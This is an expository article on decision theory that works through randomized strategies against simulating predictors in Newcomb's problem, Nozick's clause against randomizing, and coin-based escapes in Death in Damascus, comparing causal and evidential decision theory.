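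### Three simulations and eight cents

Neal works out the best odds against a predictor that follows the majority of three simulations. Its filling rule, given in the last section, simplifies to f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, so

u(p) = M(3p² − 2p³) + K(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is 6Mp(1 − p) − K, which is zero when

p(1 − p) = K/(6M) = 1/6000.

This has two solutions. The lower one, p = 0.000167, is where the payoff is smallest. The higher one is the maximum:

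p = 1/2 + (1/2)√(1 − 4/6000) = 0.999833.

The player should therefore take both boxes about once in 6,000 games. Her expected winnings are then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than she would expect by always taking one box. Neal concedes that this "may seem underwhelming", but it shows that randomizing can help.

The player gains the eight cents because a single simulation that two-boxes is outvoted under the majority rule. She two-boxes with a small probability d. With one simulation, the chance of an empty box is also d, so her expected loss is a thousand times her expected gain. With three, the box is empty only if at least two simulations two-box, and the chance of that is about 3d². When d is small enough, the expected loss is negligible compared with the expected gain. At the best value of d, she gains an expected 16.7 cents from the transparent box and loses an expected 8.3 cents from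 the opaque one.

For small K, the gain is close to K²/(12M), so doubling the smaller prize roughly quadruples the gain. With K = $100,000, the gain is about $840. With K = $900,000, the best odds fall to 0.816 and the gain is about $76,000.

### What if the player is one of the simulations?

So far this calculation takes an outsider's view, and a CDT follower could give the usual reply that the box is already full or empty when she chooses. But if the predictor works by simulating her, she may not be entitled to assume that. Aaronson argued in the 2005 post that a predictor able to foresee anything a player might base her choice on would have to create a copy of her. The copy would also think it was standing in front of the boxes, so the player cannot tell whether she is the copy. If she is, her choice decides whether the real player finds the million.

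Neal applies CDT to this argument. With one simulation, the player assigns probability ½ to being real and ½ to being simulated. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, one-boxing gains the real player $1,000,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it. This advantage does not depend on p, which is consistent with the straight-line payoff under the mirroring rule, so she would want to raise p to 1 whatever its initial value.

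With three simulations, the chance that she is real is 1/4. If she is one of the simulations, her act matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected advantage of taking one box instead of two is then

−(1/4)K + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × M.

If this were positive, she would regret drawing "take both boxes", and if it were negative, she would regret drawing "take one". She is content with either result only if it is zero, which happens when p(1 − p) = K/(6M), the same condition the outsider found.

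EDT and CDT agree here because Neal assumes the player expects the other instances of herself to use the same odds as she does but to draw separately. Her own draw is therefore no evidence of what they will do, so the conditional probabilities that EDT uses equal the unconditional ones that CDT uses. Neal adds that this counts against treating the player and her simulations as one person who necessarily makes one choice. If they were one person in that sense, randomizing could not help.

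The higher solution is also stable. If the player considers a slightly larger p, the advantage of one-boxing becomes negative, so she wants to lower p back to the solution. If she considers a slightly smaller p, the advantage becomes positive, so she wants to raise it back.

However, p = 0 is also stable. A player who is sure that all the other instances will take both boxes knows that one simulation cannot change the majority. One-boxing would do no good if she were simulated and would cost her $1,000 if she were real. She can therefore settle on two-boxing without regret, and she'll leave with $1,000. A player who uses EDT to compare odds before any draw can avoid this, because her choosing 0.9998 is then evidence that the others have chosen it too. A CDT follower who starts from p = 0 has no such reason to change her odds. Neal's argument shows only that CDT permits the best odds, not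 that it leads to them.

Cooper and colleagues state their general result just as cautiously. CDT may allow several policies, and the odds that are best to choose in advance are always among them, provided that the player's odds affect everything else only through independent samples of her choice and that she has suitable beliefs about whether she is one of those samples. They prove this for any number of samples and any rule that turns the samples into a probability of acting. In one of their examples, a twin in a prisoner's dilemma runs three simulations and copies the majority five times in six.

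When the number of simulations is uncertain, the player can calculate her chance of being real in more than one way. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it runs three simulations and follows the majority. The best advance odds satisfy p(1 − p) = K/(3M). On average there are 2.5 instances of the player facing the boxes, one of them real, so she might take her chance of being real to be 1/2.5, or 40%. With that belief, CDT permits exactly those odds. She might instead give each side of the coin a probability of one half and divide each half among the instances it would produce. Her chance of being real is then 5/8, and CDT gives p = 0.9992 instead of 0.9997. Philosophers call the first method thirding and the second halfing, after the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a sleeper does not know how often she has been woken. Cooper and colleagues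 build on an older result that favors thirding when the aim is to match the best advance odds.

All of this also assumes that a simulation would care what the real player wins. The simulation gets nothing and presumably stops running soon after it chooses. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for someone who has the player's thoughts, and cannot rule out being the player, not to care what the player wins. If she didn't care, she would decide as though she were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes.

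### From one simulation to a thousand

Neal's calculation extends to any odd number of simulations, n. A small increase in p matters to the predictor only if it tips an even split among the rest. Write s(p) for the probability that n − 1 simulations split evenly. The slope of the filling rule is then n × s(p), and the player's best odds satisfy

n × s(p) × M = K.

A player who may be one of the simulations gets the same equation, because she is n times as likely to be simulated as real. For n = 3, s(p) is 2p(1 − p), which gives Neal's result. For n = 1, there are no other simulations that could split, so the left side is always M and never equals K. The player should therefore raise p as far as possible.

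For n = 101 the condition becomes

101 × C(100, 50) × [p(1 − p)]⁵⁰ = 1/1000,

where C(100, 50), about 1.009 × 10²⁹, is the number of ways to choose 50 simulations out of 100. Solving for p(1 − p) gives 0.2089, and so p = 0.703. A player with these odds can expect $297 from the transparent box. The chance that 51 or more of the 101 simulations take both boxes is about one in 100,000, which costs her $10. Her net gain is $287.

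| Simulations | Best odds | Gain over firm one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0 |
| 3 | 0.99983 | $0.08 |
| 11 | 0.946 | $45 |
| 101 | 0.703 | $287 |
| 1,001 | 0.571 | $426 |
| Limit | towards 0.5 | towards $500 |

With more simulations, the majority becomes a more reliable sign of whether p is above or below one half. In the limit, the predictor follows the threshold rule, filling the box for every player with p above one half and for none with p below it. A fair coin never becomes a good choice, because with any odd number of simulations it gives an even chance of a full box, for an average payoff of $500,500.

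A predictor that runs more simulations is therefore easier to exploit. If it runs only one, the player cannot exploit it, because any chance of her two-boxing may show up in that run. If it runs a thousand, it can estimate quite accurately that she one-boxes 57% of the time, but it then rounds 57% up to a firm prediction that she will one-box. If it instead filled the box with a probability equal to the share of simulations in which she took one box, it would be a mirroring predictor however many it ran, and her best choice would be p = 1.

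Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can approximate any rule without jumps as closely as one likes, and that the best odds in the approximations approach the best odds under the rule. This result does not cover the threshold rule, because that rule jumps at one half. They also show that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation will always reconcile CDT with the odds that are best to choose in advance. Such beliefs might not help against an exact threshold predictor. If the player's odds of taking one box are 0.51, the predictor fills the box whatever the result of any single draw, so neither the player nor any simulation of her has a causal reason to take one box.

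The table below gives the best odds for each rule and the gain over firm one-boxing, first for the usual prizes and then for K = $900,000. It covers a single game, so it leaves out what a player might lose later if others stop cooperating with people who randomize this way.

| Filling rule | Best odds, K = $1,000 | Gain | Best odds, K = $900,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring, one simulation, or foreseeing the draw | 1 | $0 | 1 | $0 |
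| Majority of 3 simulations | 0.99983 | $0.08 | 0.816 | $76,000 |
| Majority of 101 simulations | 0.703 | $287 | 0.603 | $339,000 |
| Threshold, box full in a tie | 0.5 | $500 | 0.5 | $450,000 |
| Threshold, box empty in a tie | none (just above 0.5) | just under $500 | none (just above 0.5) | just under $450,000 |
| Full if any of 100 simulations takes one box | 0.11 | $881 | 0.046 | $850,000 |
| Full unless two-boxing is certain | none (just above 0) | just under $1,000 | none (just above 0) | just under $900,000 |

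## Is it fair for a predictor to punish randomizing?

A player can gain from tossing a coin only if the predictor doesn't punish it. In Nozick's 1969 endnote the predictor does, by leaving the opaque box empty if it expects the player to "consciously randomize". Critics of this *punishing clause* think it is unfair or irrelevant. Its defenders think a predictor may respond to a plan to toss a coin as it would to any other plan.

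### Nozick's endnote

Nozick gives two examples of randomizing. The player can flip a coin, or she can decide to do one act if the next object she happens to see is blue and the other act if it isn't. The second method doesn't have to be random in a physicist's sense, since the object may already be there, blue or not. In both cases the player makes her choice depend on a fact she doesn't yet know. By that standard, someone who chooses according to the digits of her phone number is randomizing too.

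Nozick's wording in Gardner's 1974 column is looser than in the endnote. In the column, the box stays empty if the predictor expects the player to base her choice on "some random event". Without the word "consciously", the rule might apply to a player who lets a chance event sway her without planning to. It also covers the phone number less clearly, because the sum of its digits is not an event.

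Both versions depend on what the predictor expects, not on what the player does. If it expects her to toss a coin, she will find the opaque box empty even if she changes her mind and takes only that box. If she tosses a coin on an unforeseeable impulse, she escapes the penalty.

### What the clause does to the payoffs

Suppose we add the clause to a threshold predictor that always recognizes a plan to randomize. A firm one-boxer still gets M and a firm two-boxer still gets K. For everyone in between, f(p) is now zero, so the average payoff is only u(p) = K(1 − p), which is less than K. Randomizing is therefore worse than either firm choice, and p = 1 is best. The narrator of *Cheating Omega*, who uses two coins, drops from an average of $1,000,250 to $250.

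This penalty is much harsher than it needs to be. Suppose the predictor recognizes a plan to randomize only with probability d, and otherwise follows the threshold rule. Compared with firm one-boxing, a player with odds above one half then gains

K(1 − p) − dM.

The first term is at most about $500, so the gain disappears once d reaches 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A predictor that spotted one coin user in a hundred would cost a player with nearly even odds about $9,500 on average. With K = $900,000, it would have to spot 45% of them to cancel the gain. If it sometimes mistakes firm one-boxers for randomizers, d should be the rate at which it spots randomizers minus the rate at which it makes that mistake. A mirroring predictor doesn't need the clause, because flipping a coin already loses money against it.

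Under the clause against randomizing, a player who has settled on tossing a coin can work out that the predictor has probably foreseen it and left the box empty. EDT and CDT then agree that she should take both boxes, whatever the coin shows, so she doesn't face Newcomb's problem. The clause gives her a reason not to settle on the coin in the first place, but only if she follows EDT or can commit herself before the predictor examines her. A CDT follower who is already looking at the boxes thinks tossing a coin can't empty the box.

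A predictor could give a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) a reason not to randomize by watching for it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each, after putting $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not choose. In one variant, she leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomize, which is Nozick's clause in a different game. In another, she watches the buyer and removes the money if she sees a coin being tossed. Tossing the coin then causes the loss, so a CDT follower avoids it as well.

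### Slips, mental coins and indecision

Every player has some chance of failing to do what she intends, because she might misread a label or faint on the way to the table. Even an agent that can read its own source code can't rule out outside interference. So if the predictor fills the box only when the player is certain to one-box (p = 1), as a reader of *Cheating Omega* proposed, the box stays empty for everyone, and the best choice is to take both. Nozick's wording avoids this result because it penalizes conscious randomizing, not accidents.

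A threshold of 99.95% allows for some accidents but does not distinguish them from deliberate choices. A player who means to take one box but slips once in a thousand games loses the million, while a steadier player can deliberately take both boxes once in 10,000 games and still get the million, plus an expected ten cents. A predictor that only samples would also need many runs to enforce the rule, because a player exactly at the limit takes both boxes only once in 2,000 runs on average.

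Some people randomize without a device and may hardly notice. As Neal notes, a player who finds the two acts equally good and just picks one may be swayed by an unconscious bias. She hasn't consciously randomized, so the endnote doesn't apply to her, but a predictor that can't detect the bias is no better off than if she had tossed a coin. The endnote does apply to the player with the phone number, because she has adopted a rule and is aware that she doesn't know its result. It is harder to say how the predictor should treat someone who half-deliberately lets her mind wander until something tips her one way.

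Oesterheld and Conitzer think a predictor could detect mental randomizing. For example, the seller might recognize the brain activity of a buyer who is thinking "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". They see no reason why this should be less realistic than predicting an ordinary choice. They also argue that the decision to consult a coin should be as predictable as any other, even if nobody can foresee how the coin will land.

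A second randomizing device doesn't help the player hide her use of the first. Suppose she rolls a ten-sided die, tosses a fair coin if it shows 1, and otherwise takes one box. This is just a more complicated mixed choice, in which she takes one box with probability p = 0.95, and the predictor only has to foresee that she will roll the die. To escape punishment, she would have to make it unpredictable whether she randomizes at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that anyone who assumes this is always possible might as well say that Newcomb problems are impossible or irrelevant.

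That reply seems too quick when the player is merely undecided. A predictor may give her a 60% chance of one-boxing because she plans to use a die with those odds, or because she is torn between the arguments and it can't tell which will persuade her. If she is torn, she will decide for a reason, and the 60% reflects only the predictor's ignorance. A predictor that punished players for its own uncertainty would punish nearly everyone. If it were 90% sure about each player and applied the 99.95% tolerance to that figure, it would leave every box empty. To apply Nozick's clause, it needs evidence that a player plans to use chance, and it must also foresee which undecided players will end up flipping a coin.

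### Should only the output count?

Neal calls the clause against randomizing "an unmotivated restriction" on how participants may choose. Everyone would think it odd if the predictor left the box empty whenever a player's deliberations involved logarithms, and Neal finds it similarly odd to forbid randomizing, which people commonly do in games.

The comparison holds for some uses of a coin. A player who works with logarithms and then firmly takes one box is no harder to predict than anyone else, and neither is a player who tosses a coin to decide which argument to think through first. It would be arbitrary to punish either of them. But when a coin picks the act, it changes how likely the player is to take one box and makes the result partly unpredictable. Neal's own analysis depends on this difference, since coins led Neal to consider a weaker condition on what players know about the predictor's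 accuracy.

In an online discussion of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper, a critic who had also written *How to formalize predictors* raised a more general objection. In the critic's view, a predictor is allowed to foresee an agent's output, or to sample it a finite number of times, but not to foresee that the agent will randomize. The argument below includes a reason supplied by another participant.

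1. We study these problems to find out which way of making decisions works best.
2. If payoffs may depend on how an agent reaches its decision, anyone can make any decision theory lose by decree.
3. Randomizing is part of how an agent reaches its decision.
4. A problem that punishes randomizing therefore teaches us nothing about which way of making decisions is best.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in that problem. They were answering defenders of causal decision theory (CDT), who complain that Newcomb's problem punishes rational people. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition the problem is fair, because it punishes anyone who takes two boxes, whatever their reasons. A predictor would be unfair if it withheld the million because a brain scan showed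 that the player followed CDT, or if it paid her according to what she would do in some other problem.

Even if payoffs depend only on behavior, a problem's designer can still stipulate that a particular theory loses. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to build such a problem for any theory X. A player must take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 when they could have had $2,000. If X recommends the opaque box, they get nothing. If X tells them to toss a fair coin, it permits taking the opaque box, so that box is empty and they average $500, while anyone who takes the transparent box without tossing a coin gets $1,000.

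The player's payoff here depends only on which box she takes. Whoever sets up the boxes only needs to work out what X permits, and can do so without examining her or knowing what theory she follows. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a similar difficulty in a footnote, with a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of one particular agent. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this intuitively unfair to that agent, but do not know how to exclude such games in a principled way. So banning predictions that an agent will randomize would not give the critic the protection the argument requires.

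Skalse considers a criterion on which two people face the same problem only if they have the same beliefs when they choose. Followers of different theories who know which theory they follow would then face different problems, so we couldn't say that one outperformed the other. But this criterion would also disqualify Newcomb's problem whenever players can predict their own choices. Under Nozick's clause, a player who uses a coin and expects an empty box would face a different problem from a firm one-boxer who expects a full one.

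Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that any theory does worse than some other theory in a problem rigged against it, so they use another test: whether an agent volunteers to lose money it could have kept by walking away. A buyer pays $1 for an empty box if she tosses a coin and the seller foresaw that she would, though she could have declined to buy. In Newcomb's problem nobody pays to play, so a clause that punishes randomizing only withholds a prize. By this test, such a clause can reveal a fault in how the buyer decides, but it is much weaker evidence against a Newcomb player.

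### Are the odds behavior?

Oesterheld answered the critic by denying that randomizing is only part of how an agent reaches its decision. An agent that may randomize chooses a probability for each act. Those probabilities are its behavior, just as the act is its behavior when it can't randomize, and EDT and CDT can rank them as they rank acts. Using a particular kind of arithmetic, or feeling wistful about a box, is not behavior in this sense. Oesterheld would also disregard a coin that settled only which act the agent evaluated first.

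The critic might answer that nobody observes the odds in a single game. If a player takes one box, her act looks the same whether p was 1 or 0.6. Her odds describe what she would do over many repetitions, so a predictor that samples has to estimate them from repeated runs. But such a predictor can still punish randomizing. It could run the player's decision ten times and fill the box only if she one-boxes every time, so that f(p) = p¹⁰. Oesterheld mentioned a similar predictor, which takes two samples and punishes the agent if they differ.

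The table compares expected winnings under four rules, assuming that the player randomizes deliberately and that a predictor applying Nozick's clause always foresees this.

| Odds p | Threshold rule without the clause | Threshold rule with Nozick's clause | Full only if p is above 99.95% | Full only if ten runs all take one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
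| 0.9999 | $1,000,000.10 | $0.10 | $1,000,000.10 | $999,001 |
| 0.99 | $1,000,010 | $10 | $10 | $904,392 |
| 0.75 | $1,000,250 | $250 | $250 | $56,564 |
| 0.51 | $1,000,490 | $490 | $490 | $1,680 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor with ten runs uses only the player's outputs, as the critic requires, and never learns whether she has a coin. A player with nearly even odds still loses almost everything. Players who rarely take both boxes lose less, and because the rule for filling the box is continuous, a small chance of taking both by mistake reduces their winnings only a little. This predictor also leaves the player at least one choice she can stand by, while one that reacts to randomizing itself may not.

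A compromise is to let payoffs depend on the odds but not on the reasoning behind them. The LessWrong reference entry *fair problem class* comes close to this. It allows payoffs to depend on an agent's choices and policies, which would naturally include its odds, but not directly on its algorithm. The entry's example of an unfair problem is someone who pays $10 to an agent that chooses X over Y because X comes first in the alphabet, but nothing to an agent that makes the same choice because it wants the money.

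Some of the critic's allies would accept the compromise. The participant who objected to judging an agent by its process was happy with a predictor that uses a 50% threshold or fills a box with a probability that depends on the agent's odds. This participant thought such rules were the closest thing to responding only to outcomes when chance is involved.

The compromise rules out a penalty for using logarithms, for following CDT, or for tossing a coin and then ignoring it. It also rules out the clause as Nozick wrote it in his endnote. Suppose two players each have a 99% chance of one-boxing, one because her hand is unsteady and the other because she decides by rolling a hundred-sided die. Nozick's clause applies only to the player with the die. A rule based on odds must treat the two players alike, so it must penalize both the unsteady hand and the deliberate plan, or neither.

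### What is the clause for?

Nozick wanted readers to think about whether to take one box or two, and a coin distracts from that question. A restriction on randomizing can serve this purpose without being realistic. Neal's complaint that the restriction has no motive and the argument about decrees both apply to this use of it, because both concern what makes a good test of decision theories. But the restriction does have a motive, since an unpredictable coin makes the predictor less accurate.

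There are simpler ways to rule out coin flips. For the basic version of their game, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer has no device whose result the seller can't predict. *Cheating Omega*'s author suggested in a comment that Omega might never offer the game to people it can't predict accurately, which would give anyone who knew this a reason to be predictable. Under either rule, the contents of the box still show which act the predictor expects, but Nozick's clause removes that connection. If an empty box counts as a prediction of two-boxing, the predictor is wrong 75% of the time about the player with two coins. If it can foresee how the coins will land, it may leave the box empty for someone it knows will take only that box.

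In a thought experiment about predictable choice, it seems better to deny the player an unpredictable coin than to punish her for using one. The clause that punishes randomizing is easier to defend as a description of what a real predictor might do. Another participant in the online discussion defended it this way against the critic, arguing that people can sometimes predict that somebody will randomize, and that artificial agents may face such predictors when the stakes are very high, so it counts against a decision theory if its followers lose money there. The critic replied that people can also predict which theory an agent follows and punish the agent for that, but conceded that the line between fair and unfair problems is partly a matter of mathematical taste.

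Taste is a reason to leave a problem out of a theory, but it doesn't help an agent that faces the problem. An analogy from the critic's side suggests how the agent might cope. If a teacher takes off marks for crossings-out, a student can do the rough work on another sheet and hand in a clean copy. Similarly, a player who knows that the predictor punishes randomizing can compare one-boxing with a coin and one-boxing without it like any other options. If a real predictor punished the use of logarithms, a sensible player would avoid them too.

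A real predictor also needs a reason to punish randomizing. One that only wants to be right has none, because it does best by predicting the likelier act. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller has an obvious reason, since she makes a dollar on every empty box she sells. A Newcomb predictor might have one if it wanted people to take one box. *Cheating Omega* asks whether Omega should punish people who use dice by predicting two-boxing more often, even though this would make it less accurate and could make later players trust it less. With the usual prizes, leaving the box empty for one such player in 2,000 would remove the gain from randomizing. If those players were about equally likely to take one box or two, this would hardly affect Omega's accuracy.

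## Is a coin worth more against a predictor that wants the player to fail?

A Newcomb player does well when the predictor foresees that she will take one box, so being hard to predict helps her little. With the usual prizes and most rules for filling the opaque box, a coin adds at most $1,000 to her million. A *frustrating predictor* instead makes whatever act it predicts turn out badly. A player who faces one gains when it predicts wrongly, so an unpredictable coin can be worth half of everything at stake.

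### Death in Damascus

The standard example is *Death in Damascus*, a story that the philosophers Gibbard and Harper (1978) brought into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew they were due to meet in Aleppo.

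Death works from an appointment book, which he filled in long ago by predicting where people would be. A person dies if the book correctly names her city for the day, and otherwise lives. A traveler who knows this wants to be in the city the book doesn't name. If Death's predictions are always right, she can't avoid the named city by choosing where to go, because the book will name whichever city she chooses.

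Suppose she leaves the choice to chance instead. In this section, p is the probability that she goes to Aleppo; otherwise she stays in Damascus. If Death learns her odds and waits in the likelier city, she lives when the draw sends her to the other one, so her chance of survival is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If Death draws a city independently from the same odds, she survives with probability 2p(1 − p). If he foresees the result of her draw, he waits in the city it selects and she dies.

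| Probability of going to Aleppo | Death waits in the likelier city | Death draws from the same odds | Death foresees the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 18% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

As long as Death can't foresee the draw, the traveler does best with a fair coin, which gives her an even chance of escaping whether he bets on the likelier city or copies her odds. In Newcomb's problem the type of predictor matters a great deal, because some randomizing helps against a threshold predictor but none helps against a mirroring one. Small errors in the odds also matter less to the traveler. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time still gives her at least a 49% chance, whereas a Newcomb player facing a threshold predictor loses the million if her odds of one-boxing slip from 51% to 49%.

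### When being found out costs nothing

Death and the traveler are playing a version of matching pennies. In that game two people each put down a coin, heads or tails up, and one of them wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Death wants a match. If q is the probability that he waits in Aleppo, and the two draws are independent, the traveler survives with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

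When p is one half, her chance of survival is one half for every q, so Death gains nothing by learning p. If p is anything else, he can push her chance below one half by waiting in the city she is more likely to choose. Death can protect himself in the same way by setting q to one half, which keeps her chance at one half even if she learns q.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind has such a balance. The game must have two players with exactly opposed interests and a finite number of acts for each. If u(p, q) is the first player's average payoff, the minimax theorem states that

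max over p of [min over q of u(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of u(p, q)].

On the left, the first player fixes her odds and the opponent responds knowing them, while on the right the opponent goes first. The two sides are equal, so neither player loses anything by revealing the optimal odds, provided that the draw stays hidden. Without a chance device, whoever had to name a city first in Death in Damascus would lose.

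The best odds can be uneven. Suppose a traveler who escapes Death will live another 40 years in Aleppo but only 20 in Damascus. If she tosses a fair coin, Death can wait in Aleppo, and she will average ten more years. She does better if she goes to Aleppo with probability 1/3. She then averages 1/3 × 40 years if Death is in Damascus and 2/3 × 20 years if he is in Aleppo, which is 13 years and four months either way. She has to be less likely to choose the city she prefers, because that is where Death most wants to catch her.

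This guarantee covers only the moves the game allows. If Death could visit both cities whenever he foresaw that the player would use a coin, she would die whatever odds she gave the coin. The theorem also does not protect a Newcomb player, because a Newcomb predictor need not be trying to minimize her winnings.

### A coin for a small fee

Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) uses the coin to argue against CDT. In his version, the traveler can choose a city herself or pay a small fee to let a fair coin choose for her, and Death can't foresee how the coin will land. Soares and Levinstein's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017) assigns dollar values to the problem, where the traveler values her life at $1,000, travel is free, and the coin costs $1. If she refuses the coin, Death always predicts her choice of city correctly.

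CDT tells the traveler to treat Death's location as fixed. Let q now be her own probability that he is in Aleppo. Her options then have these values:

- Staying in Damascus is worth $1,000 × q.
- Going to Aleppo is worth $1,000 × (1 − q).
- Buying the coin is worth the average of the two, minus the fee, which is $500 − $1 = $499.

The values of the two cities add up to $1,000, so at least one is worth $500 or more. Whatever she believes about Death, CDT ranks some city above the coin. A smaller fee makes no difference, because the coin's value before the fee is the average of the two cities' values, which can't exceed the larger one. In *On Dicing with Death* (2018), Lu goes through Ahmed's version of the calculation, which also lists how the coin would land, and accepts it as correct.

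The advice to refuse the coin looks terrible in practice. If a thousand travelers follow it, they all die, whereas about 500 would live if they all bought the coin. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even firm defenders of CDT would refuse the coin if they were actually in Damascus.

EDT recommends buying the coin for any fee below $500, because a traveler who learned that she was about to choose a city herself would expect to die, while one who learned that she was about to buy the coin would expect an even chance of surviving. The argument doesn't require a perfect predictor. If Death is right about 90% of those who choose for themselves, the coin raises the chance of survival from 10% to 50%, which is worth up to $400. CDT still recommends paying nothing for it.

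Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, reach the same conclusion using a mathematical language for random processes and the constraints on them. In their computer model, a third of merchants always flee, a third always stay and a third toss a fair coin. Death knows each merchant's kind and picks a city at random for the coin-tossers. To find a strategy's value according to EDT, the program keeps only the merchants who follow it and averages their payoffs. The coin has the highest value. The paper prints that value as 445.5, but the four equally likely payoffs in its table (0, 999, 1,000 and −1) average 499.5. The printed number is probably a slip, and the coin is the best strategy with either value.

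Authors disagree about whether Death can foresee that the traveler will use the coin. Lu assumes that he can, as do Soares and Levinstein, while Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, assumes that he can't. With a fair coin, this doesn't affect her chances of avoiding Death, because the coin is equally likely to send her to either city, wherever he waits.

Defenders of CDT can't simply repeat what they say about Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 can say that the opaque box was empty and she took all the money there was, but a traveler who dies in Aleppo has no such defense, because by CDT's own reasoning she would have lived if she had stayed in Damascus. Soares and Levinstein think CDT leaves out a real dependence here. They favor functional decision theory, on which an agent should choose as if she were settling the output of her decision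 procedure everywhere it runs, including in Death's prediction. Death goes to Aleppo if her procedure outputs Aleppo, but if it outputs a coin toss, he can learn from his copy of the procedure only that she will toss the coin.

### Is refusing the fee defensible?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends CDT in a blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*. He objects that Ahmed's calculation stops too early. As the traveler becomes inclined to stay in Damascus, she should come to think that Death is there, which makes Aleppo look better. If she leans towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better for the same reason. She therefore ends up exactly undecided between the two cities. Something other than reasoning then has to break the tie, and what happens to her depends on whether Death can also foresee how it breaks.

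Schwarz works through the possibilities. In the dollar version of the problem, the average results are as follows.

| What Death can foresee | CDT follower | EDT follower |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500 | $499 |
| The coin but not the tie-break | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

Ahmed's problem is in the third row, where EDT does better. Schwarz points out that CDT does better in the first two rows, so the story seems to count against EDT at least as often as against CDT.

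That tally makes EDT look worse than it should. In the first row, its follower pays a dollar for a coin, even though staying undecided is free, only if staying undecided isn't counted among her options. If it is, EDT values it at $500 and prefers it to the coin. In the second row, EDT finds the two cities equally bad, so its follower may also need something to break the tie, and Death can't predict how the tie will be broken. The $0 applies to a follower who firmly picks a city, which EDT permits but doesn't require.

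Schwarz then looks more closely at the third row and argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there after all. If Death can foresee how the tie will break, an undecided traveler is sure to die. Any definite choice looks better to her than that, because she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. But as soon as she leans towards one city, the other looks better. If she becomes sure she will buy the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks better, since it offers the same even chance without the fee. CDT therefore doesn't recommend anything she could do.

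Schwarz admits that this is "a little awkward" but finds some appeal in it, and raises the fee to show why. Suppose the traveler must give up her arms to use the coin. If she is confident that she will do so, she is also confident that Death's location has nothing to do with where the coin will send her. She could then argue that she should walk to Aleppo and keep her arms. This argument is good at that moment, but a traveler who acts on it is choosing a city for herself, and Death will have foreseen her choice.

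CDT might give no answer in such a case. Alternatively, Schwarz suggests, it could add a rule for choosing among unstable states of mind by comparing how much the traveler can expect in each. She can expect $499 if she is set on buying the coin and nothing if she is set on a city, so under this rule she would buy the coin. This is the right answer, but the rule ranks each decision by what she could expect on learning that she had made it, which is very close to what EDT does.

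Lu defends CDT by attacking Ahmed's argument. Lu asks why the traveler should pay for a coin toss when she could toss the penny she was going to pay with. That is good advice if Death can't foresee how her own penny will land. Ahmed's argument needs a Death who can foresee everything except the coin for sale, and Lu doubts that such a predictor makes sense. Death can't be relying on statistics about her past, because nothing in her past resembles this meeting. Lu argues that simulating her deliberation wouldn't help him either, because the simulation would end up as undecided as she is, and even she can't tell what she'll do next.

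The argument about simulation fails because the traveler may be unable to predict how she will break the tie even though her brain settles it deterministically. A simulation that included this process would let Death predict her choice, but not the outcome of a quantum coin.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks. Both goalkeepers save 99% of the shots they face, and the kicker has a gadget that makes the direction of her shot random but leaves a small scar on her hand. The first goalkeeper reads her movements as she kicks, so she should obviously use the gadget to prevent this. The second predicts her shot when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then scar her without helping her, and suspects that people who want to buy the coin are confusing Death with the first goalkeeper.

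But if the second goalkeeper really saves 99% of ordinary shots with his eyes closed, players score 1% of the time without the gadget and 50% of the time with it. The gadget seems useless only if we doubt the 99% figure, which would be natural, since no real goalkeeper could do this. Lu concedes that followers of CDT will do badly against Death if the problem makes sense and they can't randomize for free, but blames bad luck rather than their theory.

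### The Frustrater

Some people distrust intuitions about Death, and in 2019 the philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published a problem that involves only money. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has already put a total of $100 in the boxes. It put the whole $100 in B if it predicted she would take A, and in A if it predicted she would take B. If it predicted she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

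CDT never recommends the envelope. The boxes average $50 however the money is divided, so the agent will expect at least $50 from one of them, whatever she believes. Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope, because people who take a box usually find it empty. Solomon considers a predictor that is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly. Someone who takes a box against this predictor has a 5% chance of finding $100 and a 5% chance of finding $50, for an average of $7.50.

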